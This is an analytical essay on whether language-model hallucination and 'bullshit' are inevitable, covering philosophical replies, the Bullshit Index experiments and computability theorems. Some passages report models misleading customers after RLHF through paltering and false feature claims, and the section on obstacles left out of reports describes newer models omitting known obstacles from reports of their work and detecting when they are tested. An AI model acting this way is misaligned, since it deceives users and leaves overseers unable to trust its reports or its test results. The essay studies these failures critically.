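In April 2025 Gunkel and Coghlan published a reply in the same journal. They agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they think we should identify it by the quality of what the model writes, without considering the model's attitudes. Jeremy Wyatt, who finds their case strong but not decisive, sets out three reasons they give.

One criticism is that developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and these models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They still produce some answers that are false, exaggerated, illogical, shallow or pseudo-profound, and we can call those answers bullshit without deciding whether anything in the model cares about the truth.

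Gunkel and Coghlan also complain that the comparison with human bullshitters treats models too much like people. A human bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true but is capable of caring, and it is highly contentious whether a language model has that capacity. The objection is awkward for the Glasgow philosophers, who recommended the word "bullshit" in Scientific American partly because it would discourage people from attributing human features to chatbots.

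Their remaining reason is that a useful account should class only some of a model's answers as bullshit. Wyatt gives two examples. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five articles from the past ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which hold, roughly, that calling a statement true adds little to making it. ChatGPT gives a plausible list, but a search shows that none of the articles exists. In the second, he gives Claude a draft of his own article and asks for the opinion of a hard-headed referee at the philosophy journal *Mind*. Claude's report identifies serious flaws that he had missed, and he improves the article. Most people would call the list bullshit and the report helpful, but both are bullshit under the Glasgow definitions.

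Gunkel and Coghlan do not define bullshit in detail, so Wyatt supplied a definition in a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy in July 2026. He built on an account by the philosopher Florian Cova, who imagines a tourist in a pretentious restaurant in Nice ordering the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and receiving sardines in oil. Whoever wrote the menu was not indifferent to the truth, since a practised diner could guess the dish from its name. The name is still bullshit, because it seems informative but turns out to be empty. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of that inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented articles are bullshit because they do not help a literature search, but the referee report is not, because it helps to improve a draft.

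This definition may be too broad. A historian who researches a date carefully and still gets it wrong may not further the inquiry either, but it seems harsh to call her mistake bullshit. Frankfurt's concept was useful because it separated bullshitters from people who are merely mistaken.

Wyatt also defines the activity of bullshitting, and his definition bears directly on premise 2. He proposes that something is bullshitting when it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model whose answers in some setting are useless 60% of the time is therefore bullshitting there, but it stops if engineers reduce that figure to 40%. On this account, we have to know how often the answers fail before we can say whether the model is bullshitting, so we cannot use its bullshitting to explain why they fail, let alone to show that they always will.

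Wyatt's last example is a question about the birth year of Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved. He imagines one model that has learned only from medical articles published between 2000 and 2025 and has been trained to answer every question directly. This model is disposed to make up a year. Another model, which has learned from a large collection of texts on early American history and answers only when it has relevant information, is disposed to answer correctly. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters in only a rather weak sense, because their disposition to bullshit varies with the context.

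The two imaginary models differ both in what they have learned and in when they answer. Suppose we train the model that has learned only medicine to answer only when it has relevant information. If asked about Hemings, it would say that it doesn't know instead of hallucinating, even though it still has no information about her and cares no more about truth than before. Fisher likewise holds that language models can bullshit but don't have to if developers give them suitable guardrails.

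Tigard (2025) complains more generally, in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, that recent accounts "jump too quickly" to the conclusion that language models are bullshitting. Tigard advises that anyone who wants to call bullshit on a chatbot has to understand how these models function and be able to recognise bullshit. The argument by cases is open to this complaint because it infers a bullshitter's indifference to the truth directly from the lack of any intention to tell the truth.

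### What a chatbot is for

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the replies from Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan meet the Glasgow argument on its own terms only partly or not at all. If Gunkel and Coghlan judge bullshit by output, the Glasgow philosophers can answer that they were using Frankfurt's concept and that Gunkel and Coghlan are using a different one.

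Routledge therefore keeps Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In a summary for Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth to serve an ulterior motive, and that the concept doesn't work without that motive. A person rehearsing a play doesn't care whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting. Chatbots, he says, also lack such a motive. They have biases, some from their owners' politics, but a biased speaker can still care about truth. If he is right, much of what the Glasgow philosophers call soft bullshit is not bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

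He also denies that models are indifferent to truth, and this argument is more relevant to error rates. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. A model can thus track truth indirectly without understanding anything, and Routledge says its accuracy depends on the quality of its training data and fine-tuning.

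A reader objected below the article that a compass points to magnetic north rather than true north, and that it becomes erratic near the pole. The objection improves the analogy, because an indirect guide is only as good as its connection to what we want to know, and that connection can vary. For language models, it is close for Shakespeare's best-known plays and loose for PGGB. Navigators have long corrected compass readings with charts, and they can use another instrument where the compass fails, neither of which requires the compass to care about north.

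Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". Routledge agrees that it does so indirectly. Whether it also does so incidentally depends on what the system is for, so Routledge draws on philosophical work on function by Larry Wright and by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Roughly, Wright held that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood because that is why animals have hearts. Houkes and Vermaas focus on artefacts and connect their functions to designers' plans for how people will use them.

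We can apply Wright's idea to the selection argument for hard bullshit. If a model is there only because it continues text in a human-like way, then imitation is its function and any true statements are a by-product, like the noise of the heart. But suppose a developer releases one version of a model instead of another because it gives more correct answers. Giving correct answers is then part of why that version is there, and so part of its function. The same reasoning that implies ChatGPT is a deceiver would imply that this model has the goal of being right. A model's function therefore depends on what developers select for, which they can change.

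### What if training rewards seeming right?

A defender of the Glasgow view has a good answer to this. Developers can select only for answers that look true to whoever grades them, so a model tuned for correctness may be learning to look correct. *The Polite Liar* (2025) develops this idea. It argues that post-training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", and so favours an impression of reliability over accuracy. It calls the result structural indifference. If post-training works this way, we should expect it to produce models that appear to track truth, as Gunkel and Coghlan describe them. The answer is also stronger because it locates indifference in the rewards, which researchers can examine, and so does not depend on a hidden attitude.

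But these rewards do contain some information about truth, because a rater who looks up the answer will not find a false one helpful. How much the rewards favour true answers depends on how often raters catch false ones. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to some question correctly. Raters give one point to an answer they accept, nothing to an answer they find to be false, and 0.3 points to "I don't know". They always accept a true answer. If they catch half of the false ones, a guess earns on average 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 points, which is more than 0.3, so training encourages the model to guess. If they catch nine false answers in ten, a guess earns only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 points, and training encourages it to abstain. Training switches from encouraging guesses to encouraging abstention when raters catch about 78% of false answers, although the model is equally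 indifferent to truth in both cases.

The defender can still say that some falsehoods will always get past the graders. That seems likely for questions whose answers nobody can check, and a model that learned to bluff on those might keep doing so. But the cause would be the limits of checking, which also affect people. A financial adviser whose clients cannot tell good advice from bad has a similar incentive to sound sure of himself. These limits also differ between subjects and can change. A program can often test a sum or a piece of computer code automatically, so a model has little room to earn rewards by seeming right when it is wrong. It may have a great deal of room where raters have only their own impressions to go on. Researchers have begun to measure the effect with tools such as the Bullshit Index, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces to quantify a model's indifference to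 truth.

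## Measuring indifference to truth: the Bullshit Index

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley designed the Bullshit Index to measure how closely a model's claims follow its own estimate of what is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, they adopt Frankfurt's definition of bullshit but avoid the question of whether a model has a mind by relying only on its "effective belief", their term for how it internally represents reality. If a model's claims don't vary with its effective beliefs, they count it as indifferent to truth.

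### How the index works

The calculation needs two numbers for each statement. One is the model's belief, *p*, between 0 and 1. To obtain it, the researchers put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the relevant option as the start of its reply. The other is the model's claim, *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The index is then

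BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its average belief in those it claims are false, *s* is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. Because *r* is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims, the index is 0 if they match as closely as possible and 1 if they are unrelated.

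Suppose two models each describe four phones to a customer who wants 5G. Both models put the phones' probabilities of having it at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so *s* is about 0.304. One model says that the first two phones have 5G and the others don't. Its average belief is 0.85 for the first two and 0.25 for the others, so *r* is 0.6 / 0.304 × 0.5, or about 0.99, and its index is about 0.01. The other model says that the phones at 0.9 and 0.2 have 5G and the other two don't. Its average belief is 0.55 for both pairs, so *r* is 0 and its index is 1.

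A model that always claimed the opposite of what the truthful model claims would also have an index of about 0.01, because the formula uses only the absolute value of *r*. Liang and colleagues therefore check the sign separately and treat a strong negative correlation as lying. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, pays attention to the truth.

The index also separates two sources of hallucination. A model may accurately report a mistaken belief, which leaves its index low, or it may make a claim that its beliefs don't support, which raises the index. Better information would help with mistaken beliefs, but fixing the second problem requires changing how the model turns beliefs into claims.

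### Training a shop assistant to please

The main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in a virtual shop. A customer sees three products and their prices, and asks an assistant about a feature. The assistant also has a table of the products' attributes. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't include that information.

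They compared two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. Here the training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The percentages below show how often each model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after |
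|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table left the matter open, Llama-3-8b abstained 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% of the time afterwards. In one scenario, a customer asks which of three televisions has an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the model replies that the panel type of two of them is not specified and that the third is not OLED. After RLHF, it replies that the two unspecified sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". Customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of the answers produced after RLHF.

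The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval: 0.216 to 0.355). According to *Machine Bullshit*, the models had not become much worse at representing the facts. Their multiple-choice answers deteriorated less than their sales pitches, which suggests that they had mainly become less reliable in reporting what they represented as true.

### Four ways to mislead

The researchers also counted four forms of misleading speech, adapted from Frankfurt and from a book by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

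- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language that adds no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say".
- **Paltering** is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

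In Marketplace, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller, at roughly 8% to 10%, on BullshitEval, a new collection of 2,400 scenarios in which models play a hundred roles such as financial adviser or car salesperson. On a set of political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

These counts are weaker evidence than the data on product-feature claims. A language model labelled both, but what counts as bullshit is more a matter of opinion than whether an assistant said that a television has an OLED screen. For the four forms of bullshit, labels from OpenAI's o3-mini matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

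Unverified claims are the closest of the four forms to hallucination. Paltering can consist entirely of true statements, so a test that counts only falsehoods can miss it. Yet paltering was the most harmful form in Marketplace after RLHF, based on the researchers' estimates of how each form affected how well customers' purchases served them. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed slightly above 0.5. A developer who rewarded a model only for avoiding falsehoods might therefore get a model that misleads people with true statements.

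### Asking models to reason first

The researchers used BullshitEval to test whether several models were more truthful when told to reason step by step before answering. Empty rhetoric and paltering increased, rising by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in two other models. Telling a model to serve both the user and a company with different interests increased all four forms of bullshit.

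Neither instruction significantly changed the Bullshit Index of GPT-4o-mini or its larger sibling GPT-4o, which started at 0.952 and 0.987. Those figures look damning, but they come only from scenarios in which the product had a stated flaw. An ideal assistant would acknowledge the flaw every time. Its claims would never vary, so the correlation would be undefined. A nearly ideal assistant would have beliefs and claims that hardly varied, and the few exceptions could easily produce a correlation close to zero and an index close to 1. The index can't distinguish that assistant from a bullshitter unless the scenarios include products with and without flaws. (The published correlations also don't fit the formula. A value of −0.48 appears beside the index of 0.952, which would require a correlation of 0.048 in size, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.)

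The scenarios also limit what the results show about reasoning. Many prompts tell the model to sell or recommend something, and a model that reasons about how to sell a car with engine misfires may simply get better at selling it. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes models more honest, but they provide little evidence about models that developers have since trained to reason their way to correct answers.

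### What the shop experiment implies for inevitability

After RLHF, Llama-3-8b more often claimed that a product had a feature when the table showed that it didn't. The rate rose from about 12% to 68%. The model was a next-word predictor both before and after the training, and there is no reason to think it lost any understanding of televisions, so neither next-word prediction nor a lack of understanding can explain the increase. If the index measures indifference to truth, that indifference depends on how developers train next-word predictors and is not a fixed trait of them.

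However, the experiment shows only that training can make a model less truthful, not how far training can make one more truthful. A defender of premise 2 could say that RLHF added to an indifference that every language model already has. Even the original Llama-3-8b gave the customer false good news in more than a tenth of the cases where its table contained the right answer. But that figure comes from a small model from 2024, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it is the lowest rate a language model can reach.

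Another problem with the index is that it can rise even when a model's claims depend on its beliefs as much as before. For example, a model might give ten products probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 of having some feature. If it claims the feature for every product above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If training then lowers that threshold to 0.1, its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs, but its index rises to 0.48, a larger increase than the one the researchers measured.

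Something like this may have happened in Marketplace. Averaged over the three versions of the scenarios, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature 40% of the time before RLHF and 83% of the time afterwards. It was still more likely to say yes when the answer was yes, so its claims still partly tracked the truth. Perhaps RLHF mainly made it too ready to say yes, rather than indifferent to the truth. Either way, the training caused the change, and the result for a customer is much the same. But a higher index alone doesn't show that a model has stopped caring about the truth.

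### Is the probability a belief?

The index also assumes that a probability over multiple-choice options counts as a belief. In *The Polite Liar*, Bentley DeVilling denies that language models have beliefs and proposes judging their statements only by whether the system has evidence for them. On that view, a model that gives a delivery date without access to tracking data makes an unjustified assertion, whatever probabilities it computed.

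We usually attribute a belief to someone because it explains a range of things she says and does. A high index means that the model's multiple-choice answers fail to predict what it tells customers, so a higher index is stronger evidence of bullshit but also weakens the case for calling those answers beliefs. The same is true of human liars to some extent, but their beliefs show up in other behaviour. For example, a dealer who praises a car's engine may refuse to let his daughter drive it. To make a comparable case about a model, researchers could check whether the probabilities from its multiple-choice answers also guide its behaviour in other tasks, such as choosing a product on a customer's behalf.

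Whether or not the probability counts as a belief, engineers can use it to decide when a model should abstain, as long as it is a good guide to whether a statement is true.

A low index doesn't show concern for truth either. The bored railway clerk would score close to 0, since he tells passengers what he believes the timetable says. The Glasgow philosophers could therefore insist that a model with an index of 0 still produces soft bullshit, but, as with the clerk, that would be no reason to expect errors. A low index also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can faithfully report false beliefs.

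### Blaming the reward

*The Polite Liar* traces models' indifference to truth to what training rewards. DeVilling says raters contribute to the problem by marking down refusals and expressions of doubt. In one example, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it replies that it is 3:47 PM. It acknowledges that it had no way to determine the time only after the user points out that it has no live data.

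Examples like this illustrate the idea but don't show how common the behaviour is or that RLHF caused it. Marketplace provides some of this evidence by comparing the same models before and after training on approval. Its customers couldn't see the attribute table, so they were like raters who catch few false answers, and the training encouraged the models to claim more than they knew.

DeVilling also argues that calibration is not enough. Suppose a model gives each of 50 trivia answers a 70% chance of being right, and 35 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, its users can't tell that they should doubt any of them. DeVilling proposes that a model state an answer without qualification only when its confidence is above 90%, add a caveat between 60% and 90%, and lead with its uncertainty below 60%. The Bullshit Index can't measure this improvement,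 because its formula allows only "true" and "false" as claims.

DeVilling calls the problem structural, but this doesn't imply that it is inevitable, because people chose the reward that produces it. The proposed remedy is to change that reward by teaching raters to penalise unjustified assertions and value appropriate doubt.

### Obstacles left out of the report

Current models can also mislead people about their own work, and more capable models don't automatically give franker accounts of what they have done. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models that it said deliver better results on demanding tasks (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats the company's finding that both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their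 work. If a model can't find a file it needs and works around the gap without mentioning it, the omission resembles paltering, because every sentence in the model's report may be true while the user wrongly concludes that the job went smoothly.

Test results may also make the models look better than they are. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A model that detects a test might mention a missing file during the test but not in ordinary use.

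## The theorem that every computable model errs somewhere

A proof might rule out better models in the future, which measurements of today's models can't do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer such a proof and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever the models' design, training data or prompts. Suzuki and colleagues note that an encyclopedia entry and a journalist's article have since presented such results to the public as a fundamental limit.

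### Truth as a function

The proof concerns a simplified "formal world" in which any string of characters is a question with exactly one correct answer. The ground truth is a function *f* that gives the correct answer to each question, and a model is another function *h* that gives its own answer. Xu and colleagues assume that both functions are computable, which means that for each function, some program, given enough time and memory, would work out its answer to any question and then stop. Existing language models meet this condition once their random choices are fixed, because they are programs that always finish.

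During training, the model receives one question *s* at a time with its correct answer *f*(*s*), and it can change after every example. Its state after *j* examples is *h*<sup>[*j*]</sup>. By definition, a model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, for every *j*, *h*<sup>[*j*]</sup>(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*) for at least one question *s*. A model therefore avoids hallucinating only if, at some point in training, it would answer every possible question correctly.

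This definition is much broader than the usual one, a plausible falsehood stated as fact. It counts any mismatch with *f*, including a wrong sum, the reply "I don't know" and a correct answer worded differently from *f*'s. A model counts as hallucinating if it has even one mismatch among infinitely many questions.

### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of all possible questions. The table shows the beginning of both lists, with numbers as answers.

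| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 8 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **7** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 8 | **2** |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 3 |

We define the true answers in the bottom row by adding 1 to each answer on the bold diagonal. Model 1 answers 4 to question 1, so the true answer is 5. Model 2 answers 7 to question 2, so the true answer is 8, and model 3 answers 2 to question 3, so the true answer is 3. So every model on the list is wrong about at least one question, however long the list is. The argument so far guarantees only one error per model, and in this table each model gets the other two questions right.

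The rows can also include every stage of each model's training. Xu and colleagues order the rows so that the question used to show that a given stage errs is never among the examples the model has already learned from.

A small change to the construction makes every model err infinitely often. We make the true answer to question 3 differ from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3, not just model 3's. Those answers are 3, 3 and 2, so the truth could be 4. If we do the same for every question, model 3 is wrong about question 3 and all later questions, and model 1 is wrong about every question.

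A program that can generate the list of models can also work out the bottom row, so the truth function is computable. Applying the construction to the stages of a single model's training gives the main theorem, which says that for every computable model, there is a computable truth function for which the model answers infinitely many questions wrongly at every stage of its training.

The corollary about self-correction in large language models (LLMs) reads, "All computable LLMs cannot prevent themselves from hallucinating." It follows from the theorem because a model that could prevent itself from hallucinating would, for every truth function, make no errors at some stage of its training, which the theorem rules out. Xu and colleagues infer that telling a model to reason step by step cannot eliminate hallucination. The corollary leaves open how much hallucination such methods can remove.

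### A truth built to defeat the model

The proof starts with the model's answers and then defines a truth that differs from them. This shows that for every computable model there is a world in which it errs, but it doesn't follow that there is a world in which every model errs. The truth in the bottom row of the table is computable, so some program that isn't on the list of models computes it and makes no errors in that world.

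Xu and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem in an appendix. If a program can list all the candidates for the truth, one learner can learn any of them from a finite number of examples. For instance, the learner can always adopt the first candidate on the list that fits every example so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the right one eventually conflicts with an example, and once all of them have been ruled out, the learner makes no more errors.

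Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, illustrates the oddness of the diagonal world with a tester who asks a model what 1 + 1 is. The model answers 2, and the tester says that the answer is 3. After further training the model answers 3, and the tester says that it is 4. The model is always marked wrong, but we can't infer from this how well it could learn arithmetic from an honest teacher.

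Xu and colleagues reply in effect that the formal world is part of the real world, so errors in the formal world are also errors in the real one. But they do not show that the truth function used to defeat a given model describes anything people ask about. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) tries to bring the argument closer to ordinary use by asking a model for a grammatically correct sentence that it is incapable of generating. No model can do this, but no person can produce a sentence she is incapable of producing either. If a model replies that the task is impossible, it has not completed the task, but its reply is true.

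The theorem doesn't give an error rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes the version with infinitely many errors as establishing hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". That is fair for the world constructed in the proof, where each listed model is wrong about every question from some point onwards. How often users of a real chatbot meet an error depends on which questions they ask and what the true answers are, and the theorem uses no information about either. (A separate result about rare facts does give a figure for pretrained models.)

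Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities. Many familiar hallucinations are of this kind. For example, stating what PGGB stands for requires the right information but no difficult computation.

Their own experiments include a failure that the theorem can't explain. They asked five models, including versions of GPT-4, to list every string of seven letters that uses only "a" and "b", and told them not to answer with a script. All five failed. As the strings get longer, this task eventually becomes impossible for any model whose running time is limited to a fixed power of the length of its input, because each extra letter doubles the number of strings. But there are only 128 strings of seven letters, and a short program can print them almost instantly.

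The theorem also doesn't cover chatbots that look things up. The proof makes a model err by defining the correct answers to questions outside its training examples, but a database may already contain those answers. Xu and colleagues therefore call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models with outside knowledge, and describe that knowledge as a potentially effective remedy. They leave open whether it can work at the scale of real-world tasks.

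None of the theorem's premises concerns understanding. The proof uses only the answers in the table, regardless of how each model arrived at them. If we replaced model 2 with a computable being that understood every word it said, that being would still get its question on the diagonal wrong. If human thought is computable, the theorem also applies to people. The theorem supports the weak reading of "inevitable", on which every model gets some question wrong, but not the claim that a lack of understanding is the reason.

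### Making the errors rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument and even strengthen it. They construct a single truth that makes every computable model wrong about infinitely many questions. (This truth cannot itself be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model with no errors.) They then prove that, even so, the probability of meeting an error can be as small as anyone likes. Their result requires three conditions:

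- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough training examples.

The result holds for any truth and any distribution of questions, as long as every question has at least one acceptable answer. The number of examples needed depends on the distribution, and developers can't know in advance how many will be enough without some information about how often long questions occur.

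The proof uses a deliberately simple program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when that question comes up again, and returns a blank for any other question. Suppose users ask 1,000 different questions equally often. After 5,000 random training examples, the chance that the next question is not in the program's memory is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%. After 10,000 examples, it is about 0.005%. This chance also shrinks towards zero if there are infinitely many possible questions, although the program can never store them all.

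The Rote Memorizer is a counterexample to premise 2, the claim that a system without understanding must hallucinate at some rate that no improvement can eliminate. It has no understanding in any ordinary sense, yet its failure rate can be brought as close to zero as we like. When it fails, it returns a blank, which Suzuki and colleagues count as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. In the everyday sense, though, a program that only repeats acceptable answers or returns a blank doesn't hallucinate.

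It would be useless as a chatbot, though, because the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of twenty characters made from the 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that a cleverer method wouldn't help much if we assumed nothing about the truth. For any training method with too few examples, there is some truth and some distribution of questions for which the expected error rate is at least one half. They conclude that practical success depends on exploiting the regularities of natural language.

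This leaves room for the more practical defence of premise 2, that only a system with some understanding could generalise well enough from a realistic amount of data. But the diagonal argument doesn't show this, so a defender would have to argue for it separately. Suzuki and colleagues similarly say that if hallucination is a problem in practice, we should blame the training data or the algorithm instead of a limit on what is computable.

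### The price of declining to answer

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much a model that is allowed to abstain can answer without ever being wrong.

The systems in this analysis answer "Yes", "No" or "Abstain". A system is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are never wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it answers "Yes" or "No" to all of them. A system that always abstains is sound but doesn't cover any questions.

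If abstaining is not allowed, there are subjects on which no program can be right every time, even when the correct answers were not invented to make programs fail. For example, no program can correctly say, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, as has been known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Imamura uses a classical idea, computable inseparability, to show that it can also be impossible for a system to answer every question that has a discoverable answer and abstain on the others.

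A program that reads text can be given its own source code to read. Some programs will then eventually print "yes" and stop, some will print "no" and stop, and the rest will do something else or run forever. We want a checker that always finishes, answers "Yes" for every program that prints "yes", and answers "No" for every program that prints "no". It may abstain on the rest.

Suppose that someone builds such a checker. A mischievous programmer can then write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on whatever program text it reads. If the checker answers "Yes", Contrary prints "no". If the checker answers "No" or abstains, Contrary prints "yes". Now give Contrary its own text:

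- If the checker answers "Yes" about Contrary, Contrary prints "no", so the checker is wrong.
- If the checker answers "No", Contrary prints "yes", so the checker is wrong again.
- If the checker abstains, Contrary prints "yes", so the checker has failed to cover a program that it was supposed to cover.

So the checker we wanted cannot exist. No program that always finishes can separate all the programs that print "yes" from all those that print "no". Two sets that cannot be separated in this way are called computably inseparable.

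A checker can still avoid every error by abstaining on Contrary. For example, it could run each program for a million steps, report the result if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise abstain. It would never be wrong, and raising the limit to a billion steps would let it answer more questions without introducing errors. No finite limit would cover every program that eventually stops, but coverage can keep growing while the hallucination rate stays at zero. Computability rules out full coverage without errors here, but it doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate.

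The trade-off also depends on the subject. Imamura's example is a formal theory of arithmetic, in which a statement may be provable, refutable or neither. In theories strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always finishes can answer "Yes" to everything provable and "No" to everything refutable, even if it can abstain on the rest. If the theory includes only addition, an algorithm can settle every question, so this limit disappears. Imamura adds that the result doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate, and that it applies equally to neural networks and hand-written rules. Like the diagonal argument, the result is no reason to expect a system that understands to do better.

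### Changing worlds and competing components

The result about rare errors depends on users asking the kinds of questions that appeared in training. Bowen Xu rejects that condition and assumes an open world, in which space, time and the range of tasks are unbounded and the future need not resemble the past. On this view, errors of memory can be corrected because the right answer was in the training data, but errors of generalisation are inevitable because no finite experience can guarantee correct answers to new questions. Bertrand Russell's turkey makes the second kind of error when, after being fed at the same time every day, it expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

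Bowen Xu also addresses two possible engineering fixes. A separate program that detects errors would itself have to generalise to new cases, and a model that abstained on everything it hadn't memorised would be of little use. If we tell a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, we expect it to work out that twice 1 is 2.

This argument is more realistic than the diagonal one, because the world does change. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't determine how often errors will happen, and Bowen Xu grants that they can become rare or negligible in restricted domains. The argument also doesn't depend on a lack of understanding. People have to generalise from finite experience too, and Xu says they make the same kinds of errors.

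*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, by Samsung researcher Michal Karpowicz, assumes that a model's components compete to shape the answer, like bidders in an auction. The theorem applies when all of the components contain the same relevant fact and compete to assert it. In that case, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best available answer.

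The conflict disappears if one available answer expresses all of the relevant truth. Even where the conflict remains, the theorem doesn't imply that the answer is false, because a model can be more confident than its components justify and still be right. Karpowicz states that the result does not cover every model or every query and leaves experimental tests to future work.

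## Unknown birthdays: a statistical floor for pretrained models

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from her name or job. A model can give the date reliably only if the date was in text it has processed, and for many people the training text mentions it once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

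The diagonal argument gives no error rate, but a theorem about facts like these does. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version, which applies to models that closely imitate their training text, as pretraining encourages. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know", and *Nature* published a version of their work in April 2026.

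### Why a good predictor invents dates

Predicting text is a different task from stating facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write such sentences. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write its own sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, food and place never happened.

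If the training text never gives a woman's birthday, the best prediction after "she was born on" gives each date a chance of about 1 in 365. A model that writes by drawing from those probabilities will name a date and be wrong about 364 times out of 365, even though nobody with the same information could have predicted better.

### The "is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and they count "I don't know" as valid. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model can't have copied its errors from that text.

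Half of the items in the test come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. Someone who can't tell the difference gets half of the items wrong. Any language model can take the test if we count it as answering "valid" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The theorem then says:

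error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- **The error rate** is the probability that what the model writes is an error.
- **The misclassification rate** is the share of test items that the model judges wrongly.
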